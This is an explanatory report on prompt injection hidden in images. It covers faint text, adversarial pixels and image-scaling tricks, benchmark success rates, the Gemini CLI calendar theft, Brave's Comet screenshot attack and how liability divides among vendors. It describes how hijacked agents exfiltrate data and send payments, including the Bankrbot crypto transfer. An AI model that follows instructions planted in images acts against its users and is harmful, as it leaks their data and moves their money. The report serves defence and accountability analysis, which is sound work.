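# Who is responsible for defending against prompt injection hidden in images

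## How images carry instructions, and why no party can stop them alone

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a language model. The attacker writes instructions into something the model will process, such as a web page or a job application, and the model acts on them as though they came from the user. The term dates from 2022 and first described attacks in plain text. Many models now also process images, such as receipts, forms, screenshots and medical scans. In an image-borne prompt injection, instructions placed in an image cause one of these vision-language models to act against the user's wishes.

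A successful attack of this kind makes a chatbot give a wrong answer. It can do more damage through an agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools, because those tools may include email, files or a bank account. Several businesses are usually involved in building and running a single agent. The model provider trains the model and offers it to others, directly or through a cloud service. The application vendor, sometimes the same company, builds a product around the model. The deployer uses the product in its own business. When an agent follows an attacker's instructions, each business can point, often correctly, to something another could have done to prevent it.

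In an invented example, the invoice case, a manufacturer receives several hundred supplier invoices a month, most of them as scans. It processes them with a payment agent bought from a software firm. The firm built the agent on another company's vision-language model, which it rents through a cloud service. The agent reads each invoice and instructs the bank to pay, and the manufacturer has set it to do so without a person's approval. One day an accounts clerk passes on a scan that looks like an ordinary invoice from a regular supplier but contains text that the model can read and the clerk cannot see. The agent follows that text and sends $400,000 to an account the attacker controls, and the money is gone before anyone notices.

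### From pixels to tokens

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, pieces a few characters long, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. In most current designs, a vision encoder divides an image into small patches and turns them into lists of numbers in the same format. These lists, called image tokens, then sit in one sequence with the user's question and the developer's instructions.

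The model relates tokens to one another through a mechanism called attention. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *AVERT*, a proposal for a defence, write out what one attention unit computes at a given position in the sequence:

output = Σ (weight × value) over the image tokens + Σ (weight × value) over all other tokens

The value is the information a token contributes, and the weight is how much this position draws on it. The formula writes the image and the text as separate sums, but the model adds them into a single result, and nothing in that result marks one part as material to read and the other as an instruction to follow. If the image tokens push the next word towards a particular account number, the effect is the same as if the user had typed the number.

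The weakness is older than image input. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained it for the Centre on 8 December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data to the database separately so that it cannot run the data. A language model cannot separate instructions from data in this way, because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

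David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. The payment agent in the invoice case fits this description because it can move the manufacturer's money and the sender of an invoice cannot. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" and that designers should plan for that.

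Training gives models a tendency to ignore stray commands. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found that leading commercial models often did not let text in a picture override a user's explicit request. They suggest this is possibly because models get less training in following instructions that arrive through images, and so tend to treat such text as part of the document. This tendency makes each attack less likely to succeed, but an attacker can try more than once.

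### What an attacker can put in a picture

The simplest way to put an instruction in an image is to write it in plain, readable text. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of how well vision-language models follow instructions, reports that clearly visible printed or handwritten false tasks can distract models from what the user asked. A person looking at the image could spot this text, but companies buy invoice-processing agents so that employees don't have to look at the invoices.

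Chen and colleagues measured how often readable text in an image can make a model do what an attacker wants. They paired each of 100 questions about document images with a different attacker goal, such as making a specific payment. The models were told to use the relevant tool only if the user's request explicitly required it, and an attack succeeded only if the model called exactly the tool the attacker wanted, with exactly the right details. An automated search tried up to 1,600 wordings of a short line on each document. The attack success rate was 47% for both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three models now have successors. In a parallel test, the models were given a fictional person's private details and told not to reveal them, and the attack extracted the targeted detail in 90% to 99% of cases.

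Text can also be too faint or too small for a person to notice. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) embedded such instructions in ordinary photographs and redirected models with them, though Chen and colleagues point out that the test included no competing user request, which makes the attack easier. In their own test, which included one, the success rate for text that nearly matched the colour of the page fell to 0% on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 but was still 77% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. So whether the attack in the invoice case works may depend on which model the software firm chose to rent, and the manufacturer probably had no say in that choice.

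Some attacks contain no text. The attacker calculates small changes to the colours of many pixels, so that the vision encoder's output pushes the model towards a chosen response. A person sees a normal picture, perhaps a little grainy. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, a peer-reviewed 2025 paper, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used altered pixels to control the style, sentiment or point of view of a model's answers. The answers still drew on what the picture showed, so a user would have little reason to suspect anything.

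Filters are the obvious countermeasure, but instructions carried as altered pixels, faint text or legible text each get past them differently. A filter that checks only typed text misses all three because it never examines the image. Character-recognition software can turn words in the image into text for a filter to check, but altered pixels contain no words to recognise. The software may also miss faint text that the model picks up, because the two are separate programs with separate thresholds. It can read legible text, but the filter must still judge whether that text is malicious. This is difficult because a malicious instruction to send a stated sum to a stated account can look very much like a legitimate invoice.

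Chen and colleagues tried several versions of the character-recognition defence. In one, a smaller model extracted the text from the page, leaving out anything that looked like an injection, and the main model received this cleaned text together with the picture. Attacks still succeeded 38% of the time on GPT-5.5, 19% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A version that kept all the text but surrounded it with warnings reduced these rates to 21%, 6% and 5%. These figures probably overstate how well the defences work, since the researchers tuned the images against unprotected models and did not retune them afterwards. Lists of forbidden phrases are weaker still because, as David C notes, an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

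### Disturbed answers and hijacked answers

Published success rates for attacks that alter an image's pixels are often between 60% and 80%. Liu and Lao (2026) argue in *VisInject* that such figures count both answers that merely differ from the model's answer to the clean image and answers that contain what the attacker wanted.

To measure the two separately, they combined two published attack techniques and made 147 altered pictures from seven originals, aiming at seven target phrases that included a web address and a request for a card number. They tested the pictures on four small open models: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2-VL-2B, DeepSeek-VL-1.3B and BLIP-2-OPT-2.7B. Each model answered the same harmless questions about the clean and altered versions of each picture, producing 6,615 pairs of answers. A text-comparison program scored how much the wording had changed, and another AI model judged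 the change in meaning and whether the attacker's content appeared.

| Effect of the altered picture | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Wording of the answer changed markedly | 66.4% |
| Meaning changed substantially or completely | 46.6% |
| Answer contained anything related to the attacker's phrase | 0.756% (50 pairs) |
| Answer contained the phrase or a close variant | 0.287% (19 pairs) |
| Answer contained the phrase word for word, or nearly so | 0.030% (2 pairs) |

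The pooled figures combine models that behaved very differently. BLIP-2 compresses every picture into 32 tokens before the language model receives it, and its answers did not change on any of its 2,205 pairs. The other three models changed their wording almost every time and produced all 50 hijacked answers, a rate of about 1.1%. Liu and Lao think the compression may protect BLIP-2, but they did not run the experiment that would settle whether it does.

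Altered pixels can still be dangerous despite this result. The models were small, and Liu and Lao acknowledge that the second of the two techniques tends to wipe out the details of the attacker's phrase. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks tuned directly against the target model by using its internal parameters. On four somewhat larger open models, average success rates were between 86% and 90%. The parameters of commercial models are private, and the three pixel-based methods that Chen and colleagues tried against Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded between 0% and 10% of the time. This evidence suggests that altered pixels are mainly a danger to products that run on openly downloadable models, and a vendor that chooses such a model takes on more of that danger.

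The difference between disturbing an agent and hijacking it matters for assigning responsibility. A disturbed payment agent misreads an amount or produces a command the bank rejects, errors that any automated system makes. A hijacked agent can send money to a thief, which requires entering the correct account number in the correct field. Anyone who quotes an attack success rate in a dispute over such a loss therefore needs to say whether the testers counted disturbances or hijackings. Liu and Lao also found that documents were the images most open to hijacking, and a scanned shipping bill was the most vulnerable. Shown the altered bill, one model described bank and account-number details that it had not mentioned when shown the clean one.

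### Why no defence closes the gap

Nguyen and colleagues propose a defence that compares a model's internal activity on each picture with its activity on clean pictures to find unusual patterns. If the answer depends on those patterns, the system removes them and generates the answer again. Against attackers unaware of the defence, it cut the average attack success rate from 86–90% to at most 0.6%, and the models kept at least 96% of their ordinary performance.

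The researchers then gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence, in a test on one model, Qwen2-VL. The attack's success rate went back up to between 23% and 26%. When the attacker also tried to evade the detection step, the attack grew weaker, and its success rate fell to between 0% and 15%. That is a respectable result for a defence, but it is still far from a failure rate that a finance department would accept, and it covers only altered pixels. The method also works inside the model, so only someone who runs the model can install it. The software firm in the invoice case could not, because it rents its model through a cloud service.

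Simpler measures worked on some models but not others in the tests by Chen and colleagues. A standing rule against using tools in response to instructions in a picture cut the attack success rate on Gemini 3.1 Pro from 85% to 18%, but left the rate on GPT-5.5 almost unchanged at 46%. With the picture blurred, the rate was 4% on GPT-5.5 but 57% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. No measure brought the rate close to zero on all three models. The researchers write that whether such attacks can be prevented at all "remains open".

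David C concludes that organisations should treat prompt injection as a residual risk, one that remains after all available defences are in place, and that whoever owns the risk has to manage it through design and operation because no product will remove it. He puts most weight on fixed safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. He endorses a rule that when a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Applied strictly, the rule would forbid the agent in the invoice case from paying anyone, since the sender of an invoice has no right to move the manufacturer's money. He accepts that consequence, writing that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

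David C's argument concerns guarantees, and he words it carefully ("may never", "a good chance"). Someone could still find him too pessimistic and expect training to make models increasingly hard to fool. The test results give this some support, since attack success rates vary widely between models. A lower success rate is worth having, but someone still has to bear the loss when an attack succeeds.

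### The cancer-image test and what came after

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, is one of the earliest careful measurements of these attacks. The researchers asked four models to describe images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including CT scans, endoscopy pictures and tissue slides. They added instructions to report that the organ looked healthy. Some instructions were typed, and others were written in the image in large, faint or tiny letters. Across 594 attacks, the success rate was 33% for Claude 3 Opus, 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 51% for Reka Core and 67% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o missed 22% of the tumours without an attack and 89% with one.

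Faint text did about as much harm as bold text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but much less on the two Claude models. The researchers also tried having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer, and telling the model to behave ethically. Only the ethical instruction helped, and only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 64.8% to 27.8%.

Those models date from 2024, and their exact rates are now out of date. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 100 clips of surgical video and models from 2024 and 2025. With false text on screen for the whole clip, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 0.80 to 0.50 and that of o4-mini-high from 0.65 to 0.24. When asked to reason step by step about whether a patient was bleeding, the models made errors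 in their intermediate observations about flow and quantity as well as in the final verdict because of the false text. A person checking their reasoning would therefore have found a coherent series of wrong findings. Gemini 2.5 Pro did sometimes warn that text in the video looked out of place.

More recent models resist crude attacks better. When Chen and colleagues put plainly worded instructions into documents, in the style of earlier research, the instructions triggered the attacker's action 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.7, 9% on GPT-5.5 and 18% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tasks differ too much from the hospital tests for these figures to show a trend. But the same team reached 47% and 85% by persistently rewording the instructions, which suggests that newer models mainly increase the effort an attack takes rather than prevent it.

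### Attacks outside the laboratory

Prompt injection by text has already caused a financial loss. In May 2026 an attacker posted a Morse code message on X and had the chatbot Grok translate it. Grok passed the result to Bankrbot, an AI system with access to cryptocurrency wallets, and Bankrbot transferred three billion tokens to the attacker. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in the organization's AI incident monitor, values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message*, the attacker had first sent the wallet a membership token that expanded what Grok could do with it. The loss depended on Grok relaying a stranger's words, Bankrbot acting on Grok's output, and a permission system that let an outsider change Grok's access.

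Other recorded attempts caused no confirmed loss. The security company Zscaler found two websites with hidden text aimed at AI agents (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). One told them to pay a small "license fee" in cryptocurrency, and 4 of the 26 models that Zscaler tested did so, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. The attacker's wallet had received some money, but never the amount the site asked for. Another security company, Forcepoint, found ten malicious instructions on live web pages. One of them gave complete directions for a $5,000 PayPal transfer, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. By August, Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that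 criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

As of early December 2026, searches have found no public report that traces a real loss to an instruction in an image. Part of the reason may be that, as Liu and Lao remark, attackers who want reliable results have easier channels than altered pixels. Poor records may be another reason, since a company that logs its agent's actions but does not keep the images will struggle to find the cause afterwards. Security researchers still take the possibility seriously. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opened an article about malicious web pages with a notice asking AI agents not to run character recognition on the article's own images.

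The text cases are good evidence of what happens once a model has accepted a false instruction, because an agent's tools work the same way whether the instruction came from text or an image. They provide little evidence of how often instructions hidden in images will succeed.

### Who controls which part

Clusmann and colleagues traced the path of a medical image through the businesses that handle it. An outside radiologist makes the scan and sends it to the hospital on a disc or through a server, and the hospital forwards it to a model provider. An attacker could alter the image at any of these handovers. An invoice travels in much the same way, and each party along its route controls a different component.

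| Party | What it controls | What lies outside its control |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training, the vision encoder, and any image preprocessing inside its own service | Which documents a customer trusts, and what an agent may do with the answer |
| Cloud host | Access to the model, and any logs or filters it offers with that access | The model's training and the design of the agent |
| Application vendor | The harness, and any preprocessing before the picture reaches the model | The model's underlying weakness, and each customer's settings |
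| Deployer | Permissions, approval rules, and which sources feed the agent | The inside of the model and most of the harness |
| User | The choice of files to open, upload or forward | Almost everything else, including text too faint to see |

The harness is the software around a model that controls what the model may read, which tools it may use and when a person must approve an action. Preprocessing, such as resizing or compressing a picture before the model receives it, can change what the picture shows, so it matters who does it. The roles also overlap. A large provider may host its own model and sell its own agent, and a deployer that runs an open model on its own machines takes on the host's role and much of the vendor's.

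In the invoice case, the model provider could have trained the model to better resist instructions in faint text, but it could not have known that this scan was false and the last hundred were genuine. The software firm could not repair the model, but it could have required a person to approve large payments. The manufacturer could have withheld permission to make payments, which would certainly have prevented the loss.

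No party can guarantee that the model will never follow a planted instruction, but the vendor or the deployer can make sure that following one does little harm, for instance with a fixed rule that blocks payments to any account not already on file. Such a rule would have prevented the $400,000 loss, though not the injection itself. It would also have delayed payments to every honest supplier that changed banks, and each further rule of this kind leaves people to do some of the work the manufacturer bought the agent to do. After a loss, the parties would argue about how much of that inconvenience a deployer should accept and how much safety it may expect from the companies further up the chain. The clerk who forwarded the scan has the best excuse, because they looked at the invoice and saw nothing wrong.

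## Google and the images that changed when resized (August 2025)

In August 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits published *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, which describes pictures that look harmless at full size but show written instructions once an AI product shrinks them. In the main demonstration, one such picture caused Google's Gemini CLI to send a user's calendar data to an attacker. Gemini CLI lets users give tasks to Google's Gemini models by typing commands in a terminal. Google supplied both the program and the model.

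Google said that the attack worked only if a user had switched off a protection, and that it revealed no flaw in the default configuration. If Google is right, much of the responsibility moves from the supplier to the customer. Other suppliers could make the same argument after many attacks, since agents tend to have some setting that a more careful customer would have left unchanged.

### Why shrinking a picture can change it

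AI products often shrink large pictures before passing them to the model, partly to save computing. Suppose a product reduces a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 1,000 by 750. Each pixel in the small version then replaces 16 in the original. The crudest method keeps one of the 16 and discards the rest. Other methods blend neighbouring pixels:

new pixel = Σ (weight × original pixel) over the pixels nearby

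The weights are unequal, so a few of the original pixels largely determine the result. This hardly matters in an ordinary photograph, because neighbouring pixels are much alike. But an attacker can make those few pixels differ from their neighbours, so that the small version contains words nobody would notice in the large one.

Trail of Bits compares the process to sampling a patterned ribbon as it runs past. If the samples are too far apart, the pattern pieced together from them can look completely different from the ribbon's.

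The model therefore receives ordinary, readable text. This gives the attack an advantage over altered pixels that contain no words, which seldom worked on the leading commercial models in tests by Chen and colleagues. Character-recognition software could find the words in the shrunken picture but would probably miss them in the original, so a filter has to check the shrunken version. Only someone who runs the resizing step, or knows exactly how it works, can set up such a filter.

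Google could have known of the danger, because Lohn (2020) had warned five years earlier in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, a report for Georgetown University, that a picture could look completely different once resized for a machine to process, and that the default settings of some common systems were vulnerable. The older attacks mostly targeted image-recognition systems that needed every picture to be the same size, and usually tried to make them label a picture wrongly. The consequences are more serious when the system can follow written instructions and use tools.

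### The calendar theft and the other products

For the calendar theft, the researchers connected Gemini CLI to Zapier, a service that links thousands of apps, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an agent use outside tools. The user uploaded what looked like an ordinary picture. Gemini CLI shrank it, or had it shrunk, without showing a preview. The model read the hidden text, used Zapier's tools to collect data from Google Calendar and emailed the data to the attacker's address. The program never asked the user to confirm.

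The researchers also got image-scaling attacks to work on:

- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's API, the connection through which other software uses the model
- Vertex AI Studio, Google's workbench for developers, with a Gemini model behind it
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI product from another company

The researchers concluded that the weakness extends far beyond these products. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture but sent the model the smaller one, so a developer who checked the display would not have seen what the model received.

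The calendar theft was clearly a hijacking, but there is less evidence for the other products. In its September newsletter, Trail of Bits (2025) claimed to have also extracted data through Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant and Genspark, but the original article describes only the calendar theft in detail. The demonstrations show that the attack was possible on products people were using, but the article gives no success rates.

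### What followed the disclosure

Security researchers usually practise coordinated disclosure, reporting a flaw privately to the vendor and publishing it after an agreed or customary delay. There is little public record of that process in this case. The Trail of Bits article includes no timeline or vendor reply, and SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* includes no comment from Google.

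The technology site Tecnobits reports in *Orders in a photo* that the researchers disclosed the attack privately through 0Din, a Mozilla programme for flaws in AI systems. It adds that Google acknowledged a significant challenge for the industry and had no evidence of real-world exploitation. The article gives no source for these statements and no date for the private report, so they are weak evidence and don't show whether Google had days or months to respond before publication.

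The image-resizing flaw does not appear to have a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. The tracker vuln.today's *Gemini Cli* page listed one CVE for Google's command-line tool in July 2026, and GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Google/Gemini-Cli package* listed one advisory in May 2026. Both entries concern a different flaw. But both lists cover only the command-line tool, so they would not include a change that Google made on its own servers.

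Google has since replaced Gemini CLI for consumers with a new program, Antigravity CLI, which Lyalin and Mullen (2026) announced on 19 May in *An important update*. Gemini CLI stopped working for consumer accounts on 18 June, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* page. Organisations with a Standard or Enterprise licence kept it, as did customers who pay for model access through an API key. Lyalin and Mullen attributed the change to demand for several agents working together and did not mention security. The change is not evidence that Google altered how this or any other tool resizes images.

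### Whose default it was

The protection in Google's argument is the confirmation that Gemini CLI requires before it uses an outside tool. According to the Gemini CLI documentation as of November 2026, a setting named "trust" is off by default, and turning it on for a server skips every confirmation for that server's tools. Google advises using it "only for servers you completely control". Zapier runs its own servers, so a user who followed this advice would have left the setting off. The wording may have been different in August 2025, but Google appears to be right about the default.

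According to Trail of Bits, the researchers used the default configuration for Zapier's server, which turned "trust" on. Google shipped its product with that setting off, so anyone who copied Zapier's recommended lines switched off a protection, perhaps without knowing it. By September 2026, the setup command that Zapier gave its customers no longer included the setting. Zapier's page gives no date or reason for the change, so it is unclear whether it was a response to the disclosure.

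This raises the question of Zapier's responsibility too. It did not train the model or build the agent, but its instructions determined whether a person would see the attacker's request before the agent carried it out. Of the companies involved, Zapier was also best placed to know that its tools could send email on a customer's behalf.

The setting's name is part of the problem because it leads users to consider whether they trust the server. Zapier's server correctly carried out the requests it received from Gemini CLI, and the danger came from the picture. A user could reasonably have trusted Zapier without meaning to let instructions hidden in any picture they opened control its server.

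The documentation also shows that a user could easily get the same result without Zapier's configuration. When Gemini CLI asks for confirmation, the user can proceed once, always allow that tool, always allow that server, or cancel. Someone tired of the questions can choose to always allow the server and will see no more of them for it. Elsewhere in the documentation, Google treats deliberate configuration as consent, writing that explicitly passing a password or access key to a server "constitutes informed consent" to sharing it. That is fair for someone who writes the configuration personally, but much less so for someone who copies it from a supplier's setup page.

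Google has divided responsibility between itself and users differently for other flaws. In June 2025, two days after Gemini CLI was released, the security firm Tracebit reported that a command disguised as a harmless one could get past the list of commands a user had approved in advance. CyberScoop reported that Google first gave the flaw a low rating, then raised it to the highest and issued a patch. In a statement to SC Media, Google pointed to its sandboxes, which isolate the program from the rest of the computer, and to the red warning it displays for any user who "chooses not to use sandboxing". Running without a sandbox was the default, as Tracebit noted, so most users had probably never made that choice.

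In April 2026 Google published a critical advisory, OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), about two problems in Gemini CLI, with the maximum severity score of 10. When the tool ran without a person present, it automatically trusted the folder it was working in, including any settings an attacker had put there. And if a user had opted in to automatic approval of actions, the tool did not enforce the user's list of permitted commands, so a prompt injection could run others. Google fixed both problems, but the first fix broke some customers' existing set-ups.

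Google therefore accepts that a user's choice to skip confirmations does not excuse every flaw that follows. In April 2026 the tool failed to enforce a limit the user had set, whereas the "trust" setting worked as Google had documented. Google took a similar position on text characters that Gemini reads but people cannot see. It planned no fix, according to the OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025). These few cases suggest that Google fixes software that fails to enforce its own rules, but is more reluctant to treat the model following hidden instructions as a flaw.

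### The setting no user had

Google's argument explains why nothing stopped the agent from emailing the calendar data, but not why the model received a picture the user had never seen. "Trust" is a setting of one program, and the image attacks also worked on Gemini's web interface, Vertex AI Studio and Google Assistant. Those products resized images as part of their normal service. Trail of Bits had to work out from the outside which method each system used, so an ordinary customer could hardly have guarded against the resizing.

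Developers now have some influence over it. Google's *Media resolution* page, as of October 2026, lets those who use the API choose how much detail the model receives. On Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 they can do so for each picture separately:

| Level | Approximate number of image tokens |
|---|---|
| Low | 280 |
| Medium | 560 |
| High, also the default | 1,120 |
| Ultra high | 2,240 |

Google presents these levels as a trade-off between quality, speed and cost, with no mention of security. The page does not explain how the service reduces a picture, and it describes no way to retrieve the reduced version. A different level might spoil an attack tuned to another size, but a developer would be guessing. In the invoice case, the software firm that calls the model would make this choice, and the manufacturer would probably not know the choice existed.

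Google can fairly answer part of the complaint by pointing out that it provided a confirmation step, which was on by default and was turned off on someone else's instructions. Zapier is mainly responsible for that part, and a user who had been warned is responsible to a lesser degree. Google remains responsible for the difference between the original and resized images, because no customer had caused it or could fix it.

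The manufacturer in the invoice case is in a weaker position than the Zapier customer because it deliberately turned approval off. If turning approval off had been a step in the software firm's installation guide, the firm would be in about the same position as Zapier.

### Who can carry out the remedies

Trail of Bits made three main recommendations, and each needs a different party to act.

| Recommendation | Who can carry it out | Main difficulty |
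|---|---|---|
| Do not shrink pictures; limit the size of uploads instead | Whoever runs the resizing step, which for Gemini is Google | Larger pictures cost more to process, and users would have to shrink their own |
| Show the user the picture the model receives | The application vendor, with the model provider's help if the provider does the resizing | Agents often work with nobody watching |
| Require explicit confirmation before a picture's text can set off a sensitive action | The application vendor builds it; tool suppliers, deployers and users have to leave it on | It interrupts the work, and people stop reading the questions |

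An application vendor that rents a model can apply the first remedy on its own only if it knows the size above which the provider shrinks images, so that it can refuse anything larger. The researchers do not consider searching for a safer resizing method a substitute, because the attack is not limited to the three common methods they studied.

The second remedy amounts to a duty to show users the image the model receives. The researchers wanted it to apply to every transformation of a picture, even in command-line tools and APIs, and they repeated the idea in the abstract of their Black Hat Europe talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025). The case for it is partly about fairness, because a supplier that expects users to be careful about the files they open has to let them see what the model will receive. It is also fairly easy to do in Google's own products,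 because Google already has the shrunken picture and controls the screen.

A preview would expose words that appear when an image is shrunk, but not text that is still too faint to notice or altered pixels that contain no words. In the invoice case, a preview would help only if the manufacturer paid someone to look at it.

A preview matters more for deciding who is to blame. The supplier has a good argument that a user who sees the attacker's words and approves the action anyway should share the loss. It can't make that argument if the product shows the user one picture and gives the model another, as Vertex AI Studio did.

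Trail of Bits considered the third remedy, as part of a design that limits what any injection can do, to be the strongest defence. That seems right, since a request to email a user's calendar looks odd after they upload a holiday photograph, however the instruction got in. A deployer can go further and remove the tool altogether. Gemini CLI lets users block individual tools from a server, and Google's documentation uses blocking the sending of email as its example. If email and every other outgoing channel had been blocked, the agent could still have read the calendar, but it could not have sent the data to the attacker.

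## Perplexity's Comet and other AI browsers that read screenshots (October 2025)

Comet is a web browser with a built-in AI assistant, made by the search company Perplexity. The assistant can read the page on screen, open other pages and act on sites where the user is already logged in. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that the assistant would also follow instructions in a screenshot that were too faint for the user to notice. Both researchers work for Brave, which makes a competing browser.

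In Brave's account of Comet, the user took a screenshot and asked a question about it, which is what the feature was for. Brave doesn't mention anyone switching off a protection, which Google could point to in its answer to Trail of Bits. That shifts attention to Perplexity's design, especially its decision to give screenshots of any web page to a model that could also open the user's private accounts.

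### What each assistant did with a page

In Brave's demonstration, a web page contained an image with text barely visible against the background. The user took a screenshot of it and asked the assistant who the author was. According to Willison's commentary *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, which has the same title as Brave's post, the faint text made the assistant find the user's email address on their Perplexity account page and send it to an outside site.

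An ordinary browser prevents this kind of theft with the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data. The policy doesn't help when an assistant opens both sites with the user's logins and copies data from one to the other.

Comet's code is not public, so Brave could not tell how the words got from the image to the model, but it suspected that a character-recognition program extracted them. If so, Perplexity had the words as ordinary text before the model received them, and could have checked them or marked them as untrusted. If the model read the image directly, Perplexity would have needed an image filter, and the company that trained the model would be responsible for more of the failure.

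Brave's other findings from the same months involved only text.

| Browser | What the assistant did with page content | Where the instructions were | Report, reply and fix (2025) | Publication (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, summaries | Sent part of the page to the model without separating it from the user's request | Hidden text in a Reddit comment | Report 25 July; reply and partial fix 27 July; apparent fix 13 August, later found incomplete | 20 August |
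| Comet, screenshots | Passed text from the screenshot to the model without separating it from the user's question | Faint text in an image | Report 1 October; no reply or fix in Brave's timeline | 21 October |
| Fellou | Sent the page to the model as soon as the user asked to open it | Text in plain view | Report 20 August; no reply or fix in Brave's timeline | 21 October |
| Opera Neon | Processed the page's entire code, including parts it did not display | Hidden page text | Report 14 October; rejection, then a fix on 20 October | 23 October, by Opera |

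Brave showed one image attack on one browser. Willison thought the Fellou flaw was worse because the user only had to ask the browser to visit a page.

### How the vendors replied

Perplexity responded to the July report within two days, but its first fix was incomplete. In an update to Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security*, Brave said that the later fix had not fully worked either. One day after reporting the screenshot attack, Brave told Perplexity that it would publish the attack, and it did so 19 days after that notice. This gave Perplexity little time to change how its browser handles images, but enough time to reply. Brave doesn't mention a reply, though that doesn't prove that Perplexity did nothing. Willison noted that Brave's post left it unclear whether either Perplexity or Fellou had fixed its flaw.

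Perplexity handled other reports unevenly. It raised its rating of a different Comet injection after the security company ActiveFence published it, according to the company's *Perplexing* (2025). In 2026 it declined a report from University of Washington researchers, who had found conditions in Comet that could let one website take data from another.

Brave reported the flaw in Opera Neon through Opera's bug bounty, a programme that pays outside researchers for reporting flaws within a stated scope. Opera says the system rejected the report because it lacked written steps for reproducing the attack, and that nobody at the company noticed for more than five days. Staff fixed the flaw about eleven hours after finding the report. According to Chaikin and Sahib's *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon*, Brave held back its own article at Opera's request and confirmed that the attack no longer worked.

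Opera still rated the flaw low-risk. Its staff could reproduce the attack only 10% of the time, and the user had to visit a malicious page and then ask the assistant to summarise or analyse it. But that is one of the most ordinary requests for such an assistant. An attacker whose page drew a thousand of those requests could expect about a hundred successful attacks.

### The audit and Perplexity's defences

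Perplexity knew about this type of attack before it launched Comet in July 2025, because it had paid Trail of Bits to look for it. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes the April 2025 tests. The testers mapped how data could move between the user's computer and Perplexity's servers, then built web pages that stole the user's Gmail messages when the user asked for a summary. They used four techniques, all in text, to disguise the attacker's instructions as something the assistant would respect, such as a security check or a message from the user.

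One attack worked only because the testers had made spelling mistakes in it. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant detected the fraud. A browser that passes a test with one wording can evidently fail with another that looks no more dangerous.

Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, says in the article that the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Trail of Bits does not list the changes Perplexity made and refers readers to Perplexity's own publications. Brave still found a closely related gap in the month Comet came out.

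Perplexity has since described several layers of defence, including asking the user to confirm actions such as sending an email or placing an order, and warning the user when Comet detects something suspicious, according to a summary by the security company Evoke Security (2025). Perplexity also added a visible record of the assistant's actions, as ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant* reports. Confirming emails and purchases might not have stopped the screenshot attack, which only required the assistant to open web pages. It is also unclear how often Comet asks for confirmation. AI Agent Index's *Comet*, an entry in a catalogue of AI agents, reports finding no case in which it sought the user's approval.

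Another layer is BrowseSafe, which scans pages for injections. The Decoder (2025) reported that the first version was over 90% accurate, but the benchmark used to test it contained no screenshots. A year after Brave's disclosure, *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Perplexity staff and university researchers, presented a detector that examines screenshots. It caught about 93% of attacks on test pages and wrongly flagged 6% of clean pages. At those rates, if one page in a thousand contained an attack, users would see about 60 false alarms for every real one.

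Even this result may overstate how well the detector finds faint text. The injections in the screenshots were originally page text, and the researchers kept only those that another AI model could find in the picture, so the benchmark may contain little text as faint as Brave's example. A model that detects injections well in text also won't necessarily detect them well in images. In the same paper, OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 nano model fell from 78 on its best text format to 38 on screenshots, measured by F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. A vendor that lets its assistant read screenshots therefore needs to test detection on screenshots separately.

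### When the model is someone else's

The *2025 AI Agent Index* could not establish which model Comet used, but it reports that nearly all the agents it covers rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The company that makes an AI browser therefore often uses another company's model, and can say with some justification that it cannot retrain the model an attacker fools.

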